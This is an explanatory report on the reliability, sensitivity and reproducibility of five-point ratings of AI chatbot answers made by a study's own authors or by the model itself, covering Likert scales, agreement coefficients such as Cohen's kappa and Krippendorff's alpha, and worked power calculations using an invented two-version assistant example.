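# Rating AI answers on five-point scales without outside raters: reliability, sensitivity and reproducibility

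## What is a five-point self-evaluation of AI answers?

A five-point rating scores one answer from 1 to 5 on one criterion, such as accuracy or clarity. Researchers and developers use these ratings to measure the output of large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini. Many of the questions people ask a chatbot have no single correct answer that a computer could check the reply against, so someone has to read the reply and judge it. In a self-evaluation, the system's developers or the researchers who ran the study give the scores, or a language model grades its own answers, without outside raters.

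Self-evaluation is attractive because it saves time and money. Two colleagues can score a hundred answers in a few days without recruiting or paying outside raters, and a model can do it in minutes. The resulting average, say 4.3 out of 5, looks the same as one from a panel of outside raters. How useful it is depends on the scale, the rater and the number of answers.

### From Likert's scale to the single score

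The five-point scale goes back to the American psychologist Rensis Likert, whose *A technique for the measurement of attitudes* (1932) set out a way to measure what a person thinks about a subject. The researcher writes several statements about the subject, some favourable and some unfavourable, and the respondent marks each on five degrees from strong agreement to strong disagreement. The researcher converts the marks to numbers from 1 to 5, reversing them for the unfavourable statements so that a high number always points the same way. The sum is the measurement, which for ten statements lies between 10 and 50. A single response is weak evidence, because the respondent may misread a word, but over ten statements such errors partly cancel out.

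A single statement with its five options is a Likert item, and a set of such statements, with their scores summed or averaged, is a Likert scale. *The use of rating and Likert scales in Natural Language Generation* (Amidei, Piwek and Willis, 2019) explains why this distinction affects how scores can be combined. A respondent who sees all the statements together, under the same five labels, presumably reads the labels the same way each time. On that assumption, the steps between the labels are equal and a researcher may add the numbers, though some statisticians reject the assumption even for a full scale. The assumption is much weaker for one isolated item rated by several respondents, because the step from "agree" to "strongly agree" may be large for one person and small for another. Amidei and colleagues therefore point to the median or the most frequent score as a safer summary than the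 mean for single items.

Most evaluations of machine-written text use five-point scales but don't add the item scores together, as Likert's method requires. Amidei and colleagues reviewed 135 papers from conferences on natural language generation, the branch of computing that produces text. They classed 37 of the papers as using Likert scales, and only one of those added the items together. The rest analysed each item separately. Van der Lee, Gatt and colleagues (2019), in *Best practices for the human evaluation of automatically generated text*, surveyed 89 papers from two 2018 conferences and found that the five-point scale was the most popular format. Papers that stated how many ratings they used for each criterion usually used one.

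Chatbot evaluators adopted the same practice. Abeysinghe and Circi (2024), in *The Challenges of Evaluating LLM Applications*, tested their own chatbot, EdTalk, which answers questions about long education reports. Their questionnaire had one five-point item each for relevance, informativeness, correctness, clarity and hallucination (invented content). Because each item measured something different, the questionnaire gave five separate results and no summed score.

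Many studies have also replaced ratings of agreement with grades of quality. The table shows an ordinary agreement item for accuracy next to a graded one. The grades come from *Performance of DeepSeek-R1 and ChatGPT-5*, which compares the two models on clinical guidelines for spinal fractures.

| Score | Agreement: "The answer is accurate." | Grade: How accurate is the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Strongly disagree | Completely inaccurate |
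| 2 | Disagree | Inaccurate |
| 3 | Neither agree nor disagree | Neutral |
| 4 | Agree | Accurate |
| 5 | Strongly agree | Completely accurate |

A careful rater could use the two columns differently, even though they look interchangeable. Someone who is certain that an answer contains one small error might strongly disagree with the statement on the left and still give the answer a 4 on the right. The midpoint, "neutral", makes sense as an opinion about a statement, but it is hard to say what neutral accuracy would be. It could mean that the answer is half right, that it is doubtful, or that the rater does not know, and raters have to decide for themselves which meaning to use.

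Other scales are Likert scales in name only. In *Assessment of the information quality of chatbot technologies on orthodontic miniscrews*, three orthodontics residents questioned three chatbots and scored the replies on a "five-point modified Likert scale". A reply earned 5 for evidence-based information, 4 for adequate information, 3 for inadequate information, 2 for a wrong answer and 1 if the chatbot did not know. These scores represent kinds of answer, and their order is disputable because a chatbot that misinforms a patient scores higher than one that says it does not know. Averages of such scores are therefore difficult to interpret.

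A single grade may also cover several qualities. Four computer science students rated responses for *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025), giving each one a single quality score from 1 to 5, with instructions to consider fluency first, relevance second and substance third. A 3 could therefore mean that a response was fluent but largely irrelevant, or relevant but clumsily written.

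In 1932, Likert wanted to measure the respondent. When AI answers are evaluated, the respondent measures the answer instead, so it matters a great deal who the respondent is.

### Who gives the scores

Self-evaluation of AI answers is either author rating, in which the people who developed a system or wrote a study about it read and score its answers, or model self-rating, in which a language model scores its own answers. The term LLM judge is broader and covers any language model prompted to score or compare answers, whoever wrote them, so a judge that grades only other models' answers is not rating itself.

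People and models can rate answers using almost the same instructions, though this does not make them equivalent raters. Abeysinghe and Circi gave their LLM judge the same instructions as their human evaluators, except that the people saw example answers for scores of 1, 3 and 5, while the model saw one for every score.

Authors know what the system should do, often chose the questions, and usually hope for a particular result. If an answer leaves out a step, an author may supply it from memory without noticing the gap. An outside rater, who had no part in building the system or writing the study, can rely only on the text. Abeysinghe and Circi, drawing on earlier work, call it imperative to use external evaluators who took no part in the conversation they judge.

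A model has no career to advance by rating itself highly, but it is still not an independent rater of its own answers. If it made a false statement because it had the fact wrong, it will probably have the fact wrong again when it grades the answer. An outside rater may make different mistakes.

Neither form can stand in for users, who need the answer for a purpose of their own, and nor can an outside expert. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022) restates an old distinction in the literature on generated text between intrinsic evaluation, which judges a text by itself, and extrinsic evaluation, which measures how the text affects people performing a task. A five-point self-evaluation is always intrinsic, as are many other evaluations. Van der Lee and colleagues found an extrinsic evaluation in only three of their 89 papers, compared with nearly a quarter of papers in an earlier survey.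 They also cite evidence that experts' judgements predict those of ordinary readers only to a limited extent.

Only users can report whether they understood an AI's answers. *Development and Nationwide Multicentre Evaluation of Guideline-Grounded Large Language Model Chatbots* evaluated chatbots for patients with rheumatic disease. An LLM judge rated 21.9% of responses as ready for patients, while two rheumatologists, who agreed closely with each other, gave the highest grade far more often than the judge did. Comprehensibility as reported by users was 84.1%. Readiness for patients and comprehensibility are different qualities, so the gap between the two percentages is not entirely due to error by the judge.

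The two forms of self-evaluation often occur together, with the authors checking the model's scores. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) analyzes 480 responses from several models, including Claude Opus 4.7, which also served as the judge and scored the responses from 0 to 3 under a written rubric. Because of the risk of bias, the author, an econometrician, scored 50 responses without seeing the judge's scores, all of them from Claude Opus 4.7 in one experimental condition. This check can show whether the judge grades its own answers as the author would, but not whether it applies the same standard to the other models, which is necessary for comparing them.

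Authors can rate answers more easily when they have an answer key. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) used an LLM judge that was given the right answers and marked responses as correct or incorrect. Two of the study's authors marked a random sample of 235 responses by the same criteria and gave the same verdict in 95.7% of cases. Marking an answer correct or incorrect leaves much less room for taste than grading it from 1 to 5, so this figure is not a reason to expect higher agreement on five-point ratings of open-ended answers.

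### How common the practice is

For health care there is a recent count of how people rate LLM answers. Yang, Ko and Woo (2026), in *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care*, reviewed 71 studies published up to July 2025, 26 of them on clinical work and 45 on public health. They found no eligible study from before 2023, and all but one of the 71 tested ChatGPT. ("Reliability" in their title refers to whether people can trust a model's answers, and not to whether ratings agree.)

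Five-point scales appear in 11 of the 26 clinical studies and 13 of the 45 public-health studies, or 24 of 71 in total, about a third. The true share is higher because Yang and colleagues put the 14 studies that combined several methods in a separate category, and some of those used a five-point scale alongside a rubric or another instrument.

The panels were small. In 22 studies (8 clinical and 14 public-health), one or two raters did all the scoring. Another 25 studies had panels of three to five. With two raters, one harsh or generous rater shifts every average in the paper.

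Across the 71 studies, clinical and public health researchers both reported the subjectivity of human judgement as a limitation more often than any other. Clinical researchers next named the small number of evaluators, while public health researchers more often mentioned the narrow make-up of the panel and the lack of standard measures. Some researchers reported that raters interpreted the same criterion differently, could not tell neighbouring scores apart, or had received too little training. Five studies did not define the qualities that their raters were scoring.

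None of these numbers shows how often authors rated the answers themselves, because Yang and colleagues sorted raters by profession, and a clinician on a panel may or may not be an author of the paper. They list *The utility of generative artificial intelligence Chatbot (ChatGPT)* (Jin, Abola and colleagues, 2025) under panels of one or two clinicians. Its raters were two experienced anaesthesiologists who used a three-point scale. Both were authors of the paper, although neither had helped to write the prompts. The five diabetes specialists who scored the answers for *ChatGPT for diabetes education*, on a four-point scale, were independent of the author group. A table of professions would list both panels as clinicians from a single specialty.

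The review by Yang and colleagues also left out studies that were mainly about developing a model or improving its performance, where people are most likely to rate their own systems. Papers on language technology in general don't help much here either, because many give few details about their raters. In the survey by van der Lee and colleagues, only 55% of papers gave the number of participants and 18% described them.

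### A study in which the authors did the rating

Karaoğlan and Karaoğlan (2026), in *Patient Facing AI Chatbots in Digital Orthodontic Education*, state that both evaluators were also authors of the study, which covered advice on eating and drinking for people with braces or clear aligners. They prepared 40 questions in Turkish, in patients' everyday language, with eight in each of five categories, such as sticky foods and drinks. On 1 May 2026 they put every question to the free and paid versions of ChatGPT and Gemini, opening a new chat each time and keeping the first complete reply, for a total of 160 answers.

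Before any scoring, the study set out the main points that a safe answer to each question should contain. The answers were then given random codes so that the raters couldn't see which chatbot had written each one. The two raters, both specialist dentists, reviewed the scoring rules and scored all 160 answers independently. They rated overall quality with the Global Quality Score, a single five-point grade. A 1 is a poor answer that is inaccurate, incomplete or possibly misleading, a 3 is understandable but partly incomplete or unspecific, a 4 is clinically sound with minor omissions, and a 5 is complete, reliable and attentive to safety. The analysis used the mean of the two raters' scores. The raters also filled in a standard checklist for patient leaflets, which gives separate percentages for how understandable an answer is and how easily a patient could act on it, and they flagged any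 advice that might do harm.

The paid version of ChatGPT had the highest average grade, 4.88. The other three averaged between 3.79 and 4.05, and each difference from ChatGPT was statistically significant. The two dentists agreed almost perfectly on the grades.

This rating was careful for one done by a paper's own authors. The raters worked separately and from written definitions, and the coding removed the most obvious route for favouritism. They also had less at stake than developers scoring their own product, because they had not built any of the four chatbots. However, a chatbot may still have a recognisable style, and co-authors are likely to share a view of what good advice looks like. Karaoğlan and Karaoğlan acknowledge a risk of assessment bias despite the precautions. They also point out that they did not measure whether patients understood the advice, trusted it or would have followed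 it.

### Two versions and fifty questions

From here on, this report uses a made-up example that is simpler than the orthodontic study. A small team has built an assistant that answers customers' questions about software. Version A is in service, and version B runs on rewritten instructions. Two team members, who will also write the paper, put the same 50 questions to both versions and collect 100 answers. Each author scores every answer from 1 to 5 for agreement with the statement "The answer solves the customer's problem." They then compare the average scores for A and B. In the machine form, the model behind the assistant scores its own 100 answers.

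The usefulness of such a comparison depends on four properties. The first, *reliability*, is how closely ratings of the same answers agree, either between raters or when one rater repeats the ratings. Reliability on B's answer to question 12 is poor if one author gives it a 4 and the other a 2, or if the same author gives it a 4 today and a 2 next week. Coefficients such as Cohen's kappa express agreement as one number, corrected for the agreement expected by chance.

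Two authors can agree on a score that is wrong. Suppose that B answers a question in smooth, friendly prose but sends the customer to a menu that does not exist. Both authors like the answer and give it a 5. They have scored how well the answer reads, but the statement they were rating was about whether it solves the problem. The score lacks *validity*, meaning that it does not measure the quality the authors say it measures. Karaoğlan and Karaoğlan encountered the same gap in practice. On their checklist, the median score for understandability was 100% for all four chatbots, yet the two dentists flagged six of the 160 answers as potentially harmful. One of the six told a patient with braces that a small amount of gum was acceptable if chewed with caution.

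*Sensitivity* is how small a true difference in quality between A and B the ratings can show with a given number of answers. If B improves two of the 50 answers from a 3 to a 4 and leaves the rest unchanged, its average rises by 0.04 points, and slight inconsistency in either author's ratings of a few other answers will hide the gain. If B improves ten answers from a 2 to a 5, its average rises by 0.6 points, which the authors are unlikely to miss.

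*Reproducibility* is whether repeating the study with new raters or new runs gives the same scores and conclusions. The team could ask two colleagues from another department to rate the same 100 answers. It could also put the 50 questions to both versions again, since a language model seldom words an answer the same way twice. If B scores 0.3 points higher than A in the first round but lower in the second, the finding has not been reproduced. This can happen even when the two original authors agree closely, because people who built a system together can agree with each other but with few other people.

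## How far do human raters agree on a five-point score?

The simplest measure of agreement is raw agreement, the share of answers to which two raters give the same score. Suppose the two authors in the running example each rated all 100 answers without consulting each other. They agreed on a 5 for 81 answers and on a 4 for one. The first author gave a 5 and the second a 4 on nine answers, and the reverse happened on the other nine.

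| | Second author: 5 | Second author: 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First author: 5 | 81 | 9 | 90 |
| First author: 4 | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

Their raw agreement is 82%, and they never differ by more than a point, but chance alone would produce the same percentage. Each author gave a 5 to 90 answers and a 4 to 10. If two people assigned scores at random in those proportions, both would give a 5 in 81% of cases (0.9 × 0.9) and both would give a 4 in 1% (0.1 × 0.1), so they would agree 82% of the time.

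Scores this lopsided occur in practice. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) tabulates the human ratings in SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries scored from 1 to 5. Fives made up 88% of the fluency scores and 89% of the consistency scores.

### Correcting for chance

Cohen's kappa (κ) measures how far two raters exceed chance. It takes the observed agreement O, subtracts the agreement E that chance would produce, and divides by the largest improvement on chance that was possible:

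κ = (O − E) / (1 − E)

κ is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative for agreement worse than chance. For the two authors, κ = (0.82 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.

The zero means neither author's scores help predict the other's. The second author gave a 5 to 90% of the answers that the first rated 5 and to 90% of those that the first rated 4. If the team asked each author for the ten weakest answers to repair, the two lists would have one answer in common.

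Kappa depends on how much the answers differ as well as on the raters, so a low kappa doesn't mean that the authors were careless or that the answers were poor. If all 100 answers solve the customer's problem about equally well, even excellent raters will end up with a kappa near 0. The same two people might agree perfectly on a batch that included twenty plainly wrong answers. If each of them had given a 5 to half the answers and a 4 to the other half, chance agreement would have been 50%, and the same raw agreement of 82% would have meant a kappa of 0.64.

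When nearly every score is the same, kappa also depends on very few answers, so the result can be very uncertain. If the authors had agreed on three of their 4s instead of one, with the same totals, kappa would have risen from 0 to 0.22. In *Quality, readability, and clinical-risk signals of default public-interface LLM responses*, two raters scored 110 chatbot answers on two clinical rubrics and agreed exactly on 98.2% of them. Yet the weighted kappa, a variant explained below, was 0.491, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.019 (about chance agreement) to 1.000 (perfect agreement).

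Other studies have had the same problem. In *Evaluating Locally Run Large Language Models*, ear, nose and throat consultants said whether each answer would have influenced their own decision. Their yes-or-no replies were identical in 91.7% of cases, but Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement among more than two raters, was −0.028. The annotators in *Designing and Evaluating a Conversational Agent for Early Diagnosis of Alzheimer's Disease* (2025) labelled no utterances as antisocial, so raw agreement was perfect, but the chance-corrected coefficient was undefined because calculating it meant dividing by zero.

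Raw agreement is not enough by itself because it doesn't show how easy it was to agree. Kappa is also insufficient, since it leaves out how little the raters had to disagree about. A four-line table like the one above shows both.

### Coefficients for ordered scores

Cohen's kappa counts a disagreement between a 5 and a 4 the same as one between a 5 and a 1. That suits categories without an order, such as types of error, but it loses information on a five-point scale. Weighted kappa counts larger disagreements more heavily. With linear weights, a four-point gap counts four times as much as a one-point gap, and with quadratic weights it counts sixteen times as much. In the running example, where every disagreement is exactly one point, weighted kappa is still 0.

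Krippendorff's alpha (α) equals 1 minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected if all the scores were shuffled among the answers. The researcher chooses how to measure the distance between two scores, and the ordinal version takes the order of the scale into account. Alpha works with any number of raters and with missing scores. Mohsin (2025) chose it for those reasons in *Evaluating Large Language Models (LLMs) in Financial NLP*. In the running example, alpha is 0.005.

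The same ratings can produce different agreement figures depending on the coefficient used. In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), three people scored a student-policy chatbot's answers from 0 to 2. On whether the answers were grounded in the source documents, ordinal alpha was 0.894 and Fleiss' kappa was 0.848. Kappa was lower because it counts a one-point disagreement as heavily as a two-point one.

The intraclass correlation (ICC) measures what share of the variation in scores comes from differences between the answers, with the rest coming from the raters. It assumes that the scale is evenly spaced, which is doubtful for single five-point items. It also has several forms, and a paper should say which one it used. If the second author always scores one point below the first, the *consistency* form is 1, since both authors order and space the answers identically. The *absolute agreement* form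 is lower, and raw agreement is zero. Papers may also report the ICC for a single rater or for the average of the panel, and the second is normally higher.

| Coefficient | Raters | Treatment of a one-point difference | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | Two or more | Full disagreement | A plain description beside a corrected coefficient |
| Cohen's kappa | Two | Full disagreement | Categories without an order |
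| Weighted kappa | Two | Small disagreement | Five-point scores from two people who rated every answer |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Any number, gaps allowed | Depends on the chosen distance | Panels, or incomplete ratings |
| Intraclass correlation | Two or more | Small disagreement | Scores that the study will average |

Some papers also report how often raters came within one point of each other. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale, and pairs of raters came within a point in 78% to 84% of comparisons, depending on the kind of similarity. These figures are less impressive than they sound, because two people picking evenly at random from five options would come within a point 52% of the time. The authors in the running example come within a point every time.

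### Measured agreement on AI answers

The largest group of raters in these studies agreed only loosely. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI assistants support people's control over their own lives, for instance by asking clarifying questions or leaving important decisions to the user. For the study, 468 crowd workers assessed 900 responses, with an average of 5.2 assessments per response. Their materials were as close as possible to those of the study's LLM judge, which deducts points from a maximum of ten, so they were not using a five-point scale. Alpha between each worker and the mean of the others was 0.320. Any two workers probably agreed less than that, because a mean of several people's scores varies less than one person's. Alpha between the LLM judge, OpenAI's o3, and the mean human score was 0.583.

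Experts do not necessarily agree more. Mohsin had five expert annotators rate 1,050 answers about company reports from 1 to 5 on relevance, completeness, clarity, conciseness and factual accuracy. The alphas, calculated separately for each of five models, ranged from −0.07 to 0.13. In *The Potential Role of Large Language Models in Assisting Patients*, 65% to 79% of experts' ratings were "agree" or "strongly agree", depending on the criterion, but the ICCs ranged from −0.18 to 0.05. In both studies, as in the running example, raters approved of most answers but disagreed about which ones were the exceptions.

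Agreement is much higher in other studies, and the difference seems to depend partly on the criterion being scored. In *Safety, accuracy, empathy and information quality of six large language models*, five raters scored six chatbots. Their kappa for safety was 0.854, while the single-rater ICC was 0.647 for accuracy and 0.552 for empathy. In *CDTD-Agent*, thirty senior clinicians scored recommendations for one diabetes case, and the single-rater ICC ranged from 0.045 to 0.771 across eight criteria.

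Raters may agree more when they have a written list of what an answer should contain. Granqvist, Mercado and Genheden (2026), in *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery*, gave five experts such a list alongside answers from a chemistry assistant. On a three-level scale, Fleiss' kappa was 0.63 for completeness, which the experts could check against the list, and between 0.12 and 0.27 for relevance, clear structure and staying within the assistant's scope.

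Raters can agree more closely on emotional qualities than on facts. Mohsin's experts barely agreed on factual accuracy, but two experts judging AI emotional support for *What Users Cannot See* (2026) reached a kappa of 0.80 on how far the answers soothed the user, 0.69 on how far they reframed the problem, and 0.40 on endorsement. Because the experts rated only 60 answers, the interval for endorsement was wide, from 0.04 to 0.64.

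Agreement also depends on the answers being rated. In *Evaluation of large language model responses to patient questions*, two blinded reviewers rated three chatbots' advice on blood thinners. Their weighted kappa for ratings of completeness was 0.31 on ChatGPT-4.5's answers and 0.74 on Gemini Pro 2.5's. The reviewers and the criterion were the same, so a kappa applies only to a particular set of ratings, and a team cannot take one from another paper. The study gives these values the usual labels, "fair" and "substantial", which make them sound more like fixed grades of the raters than they are.

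### Why averages can be steadier than single scores

Raters who agree poorly on single answers can still produce a useful average. Think of each score as the quality of the answer plus the rater's own error. Suppose that quality accounts for 30% of the variation in one rater's scores and error for 70%, which is a reliability of 0.3. Averaging two raters leaves the quality part at 30 and halves the error part to 35. Quality is now 30 parts out of 65, or 0.46. The Spearman–Brown formula does the same calculation for any number of raters k, starting from the single-rater reliability r:

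R = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With r = 0.3, the average score has a reliability of 0.68 with five raters and 0.81 with ten. The first few added raters raise reliability the most, so an extra rater helps most on small panels like those Yang and colleagues found in health care, which generally had five people or fewer.

In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (Han, Shin and colleagues, 2026), three trained people rated each of 60 model-written interpretations of interview excerpts from 1 to 5. For accuracy, the ICC was 0.545 for one rater and 0.782 for the average of three. For preserving nuance, it was 0.492 and 0.744. These figures fit the Spearman–Brown formula because the average-rating ICC is equivalent to applying that formula to the single-rater ICC, so the fit does not independently prove that the raters' errors cancelled out.

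The formula can also estimate the reliability of a single reviewer when a paper reports only the ICC for the average rating, which is higher. In *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, three reviewers scored 900 answers on a five-point scale, and the average-rating ICC was 0.959 for accuracy and 0.737 for clarity. This implies about 0.89 and 0.48 for a single reviewer. Reliability was high for accuracy with or without averaging, but the figure for clarity owed a good deal to averaging.

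All of this assumes that the raters' errors are independent. If both raters in the running example overrate long answers, averaging their scores does not remove the bias, and the formula treats it as a real difference in quality.

Averaging over many answers also reduces random error. If a single rating has an error of about 0.7 points, the mean of two authors' ratings of 50 answers has an error of about 0.07. Raters can therefore agree poorly on which answers are better (the *answer level*) but well on which system has the better average (the *system level*).

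*How to Evaluate a Summarizer* (Steen and Markert, 2021) used 100 news articles, each with summaries from four older systems and one reference summary. Sixty crowd workers rated coherence on a seven-point scale, with three workers for each summary. Alpha, which measures agreement between raters, was 0.22 for single summaries. Steen and Markert then split the ratings at random into two halves that shared no raters or articles, as if two teams had run the study separately. They calculated average scores for the four systems and the reference summaries in each half, then correlated these averages between the halves. The mean correlation over 1,000 such splits, called split-half reliability, was 0.96.

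This result is partly due to the size of the study and the gaps between the systems, whose average coherence scores ranged from 3.52 to 5.25. Two authors comparing two similar versions cannot count on the same stability.

Mohsin's ratings show a similar contrast on a five-point scale. Alpha for conciseness was at most 0.05 for every model, so the five experts barely agreed on which of a model's answers were more concise. Yet all five gave Gemini the lowest average conciseness score of the five models.

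When alphas are low, the averages may be useful or nearly useless. In *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation* (Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer, 2021), crowd workers and three English teachers rated 200 stories by people and 200 by GPT-2, an early language model, from 1 to 5. The teachers' alphas for coherence were only 0.14 for the human stories and 0.17 for GPT-2's, but their averages were clearly different, at 4.38 and 3.73. Crowd workers who saw one kind of story at a time also had low alphas, of 0.14 or less, but their average coherence scores were much closer together, at 3.82 for GPT-2's stories and between 3.92 and 4.11 for the human stories, which three different groups of workers rated.

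The two authors with a kappa of 0 might also agree at the system level. Suppose that each of them gave seven of their ten 4s to version A and three to version B, and that the one 4 they share was for an answer by A. Both authors then have an average of 4.86 for A and 4.94 for B. They both put B ahead by 0.08 points, although their scores for single answers are unrelated. (Whether 0.08 points is more than luck is a separate question.)

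The team cannot use Steen and Markert's form of split-half reliability with only two versions, because a correlation between two pairs of averages is always 1 or −1 unless there is a tie. It can instead calculate B's lead separately for each author and for each half of the questions, and check whether the lead persists.

### The same rater on another day

Raters disagree partly because the same person can give the same item different scores at different times. *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework* (Elangovan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) cites research on recommendation systems in which 65% of users changed their rating when they rated the same item again after a short interval. People repeat extreme ratings more consistently than those in the middle of the scale, so a 3 is less reliable than a 1 or a 5.

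Granqvist and colleagues repeated five questions in their experts' task. When the experts scored a question again, they gave the same score in 82% of cases, with a weighted kappa of 0.69. The running example has the same raw agreement, but here it was well above chance. Between different experts, the average weighted kappa was 0.59. Five questions are very few, but the results suggest that much of the disagreement between experts reflects inconsistency in each expert's own scoring.

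Raters seem to rarely change a score by more than one point. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, raters saw some pairs of responses again after a substantial delay and in reverse order, and no rating moved by more than one point. A strict marking scheme also helps, though open-ended AI answers rarely have one. In *Use of Large Language Models for Automated Short-Answer Question Grading*, graders marking medical students' exam answers agreed with their own earlier marks at weighted kappas of 0.85 to 0.98.

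In the running example, the authors can measure their own consistency with little effort by rating twenty answers again after a few weeks, without looking at the old scores. If an author often changes a 4 to a 5 or a 5 to a 4, that inconsistency is enough to explain the eighteen disagreements in the table.

### Agreement through discussion

Raters can usually raise their agreement by discussing their scores. Karpinska and colleagues had two of the teachers discuss 60 cases on which they had disagreed most. The teachers first rated the stories again without seeing their old scores, and in about 20% of cases one of them changed their rating. They then discussed the remaining disagreements and reached consensus on 80% of the stories. Some disagreements had come from gaps in world knowledge, and others from an unclear criterion, such as whether slang that suits a story counts as bad grammar.

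Discussion can correct mistakes like these, but it also makes the final scores useless as evidence of agreement. In *Evaluating Large Reasoning Models Versus Human Multidisciplinary Teams in Lung Cancer Decision-Making* (Viculin, Vrdoljak and colleagues, 2026), two oncologists from other hospitals discussed the scoring rules, independently graded AI recommendations from 1 to 5, and then settled their differences. The main analysis uses the settled grades, but only the grades from before that last step can show how far two specialists agree.

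Even separate scores can mislead if the raters have talked beforehand. Suppose the two authors look at ten trial answers together and decide that an answer solves the customer's problem if it points to the right help article. They then rate the 100 answers separately, and their kappa is 0.9. But some of the help articles describe an old version of the software and don't solve the customer's problem. The scores are reliable but not valid, because both authors consistently applied the same wrong rule.

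Researchers who write a rubric may also be inclined to side with the raters who follow it. When Sturgeon and colleagues inspected cases where the crowd workers and the LLM judges disagreed, they tended to agree with the LLMs. They suggested that the workers may have lacked knowledge or time. That explanation may be right, but the researchers were not neutral, because the LLMs were applying a rubric the researchers had written.

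### Disagreement as difference of opinion

Steen and Markert cite an earlier paper by Amidei and colleagues, which argues that low agreement on generated text often reflects differences in how people perceive language. For example, one customer wants three short steps and another wants to know why the fault occurred. Two raters who score the same answer 5 and 3 on those grounds may both be reporting accurately. Averaging their scores or having them discuss the answer until they agree treats this difference as error.

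Some researchers build this view into their analysis. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), which concerns students' work, treats each human rating as equally plausible and does not construct a single correct score. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) uses the experts' agreement on each criterion (median weighted kappa 0.58) as the benchmark for other raters. By this standard, an LLM does about as well as can be expected if it agrees with the experts as closely as they agree with one another.

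Raters can agree on most cases and split on a few that are open to dispute. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) compared three human examiners with three LLMs on 15 answers to Thai bar-exam questions. Across all 15, agreement as measured by alpha was about twice as high among the LLMs as among the examiners. The gap came almost entirely from three answers on a point the regulations don't cover. Without those answers, alpha was 0.73 for the examiners and 0.79 for the LLMs.

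But not every disagreement is a matter of opinion. In the study by Granqvist and colleagues, one expert judged that the assistant had fallen short of its proper scope in 1 of 30 answers, while another judged that it had in 13. The researchers traced this to different readings of the rubric, which clearer wording might have prevented. Repeat ratings help to identify the cause of a disagreement. A rater who changes their own score was probably unsure or inattentive. If two raters repeat their different scores, they either understand the criterion differently or want different things from an answer. If they want different things, the average can mislead, because a 5 and a 1 average to 3, a score neither rater gave.

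## How small a difference in quality can a five-point scale show?

In the running example, both authors put version B ahead by 0.08 points because each gave ten 4s, seven to A and three to B. If an author had scattered ten 4s over the 100 answers at random, a split at least this uneven would have come up about a third of the time. Pooling the two authors' scores gives fourteen 4s for A and six for B, and chance would produce a split like that roughly one time in ten. The ratings are therefore weak evidence that B is better.

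They are also weak evidence that B is no better, because a five-point scale can miss a real improvement. The scale has few categories, so answers of different quality can get the same score. Scores may also cluster at the top of the scale, which is called a *ceiling effect*. Even if the scores are well spread, the team may have rated too few answers to distinguish a small difference from chance.

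### What a crowded scale hides

A calculation with invented numbers can show how much each cause matters. Suppose the quality of A's answers follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) and B's follows the same curve, shifted up by 0.3 standard deviations. If someone picked one answer from each version at random, B's would be better 58% of the time. Suppose also that the authors judge quality without error but rate generously, giving a 5 to nine in ten of A's answers and a 4 to the rest.

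The bar for a 5 then lies 1.28 standard deviations below A's average quality and 1.58 below B's, so 94.3% of B's answers get a 5. The average scores are 4.90 for A and 4.943 for B, so an improvement of 0.3 standard deviations in quality raises the average score by only 0.043 points.

To find out how many answers the team would need, it has to choose a level of *power*, the chance that a study will find a statistically significant difference if the real difference is as large as assumed. Researchers commonly aim for 80%, with a significance threshold of 5%. The number of answers per version is then approximately

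n = 7.85 × (variance of A's scores + variance of B's scores) / (difference in averages)²

where 7.85 follows from the chosen power and threshold. The variances here are 0.090 and 0.054, which gives about 610 answers per version. If the authors could read quality directly, as if from a thermometer, both variances would be 1 and the difference would be 0.3, and about 175 answers would be enough.

Having only five categories causes very little of that loss. If stricter authors spread A's answers evenly, with 20% at each score, B's average would be 3.40 against A's 3.00, and the team would need about 195 answers per version. The five categories therefore raise the number from 175 to 195, and crowding raises it to 610.

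| How the authors score in the model | Distribution of A's scores | Answers needed per version |
|---|---|---|
| Quality read directly | Continuous | 175 |
| Seven grades | 14% at each | 190 |
| Five grades | 20% at each | 195 |
| Three grades | 10%, 45%, 45% | 235 |
| Two grades in use | 10%, 90% | 610 |

The row with three grades assumes that the generous authors split their 5s into two equal groups, for example answers that only solve the problem and answers that also leave the customer nothing to ask. This extra grade cuts the number of answers needed from 610 to about 235, while going from five evenly filled grades to seven reduces it by about five.

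With 50 answers per version, the generous authors would have a 13% chance of detecting B's improvement. If A got five 4s and forty-five 5s, even a flawless B, with fifty 5s, would not be significantly better. The versions would differ on five questions, all in B's favour. If neither version were better, all five differences would favour the same version one time in sixteen, or 6.25%, which is above the 5% threshold for significance.

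These numbers apply to two unrelated sets of answers, but the team put the same questions to both versions. A hard question tends to lower the quality of both answers, and comparing the versions question by question removes that shared effect. If the quality of the two answers correlates at 0.5, the comparison would take about 90 questions with direct readings, instead of 175. With the crowded scores it would still take about 475, because the ceiling also hides most of the correlation.

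Rater error further increases the number of answers needed. For direct readings, the team can account for this by dividing the number of answers by the reliability of the scores. With the single-rater reliability of 0.3 used earlier, 175 answers becomes about 580. Averaging two raters reduces that to about 380.

### Crowding in real ratings

The assumption that nine in ten answers get the top score is plausible. The fluency scores in SummEval were about as concentrated at the top of the scale, and in the orthodontic study by Karaoğlan and Karaoğlan, a chatbot with perfect scores would have beaten the paid version of ChatGPT by only 0.12 points.

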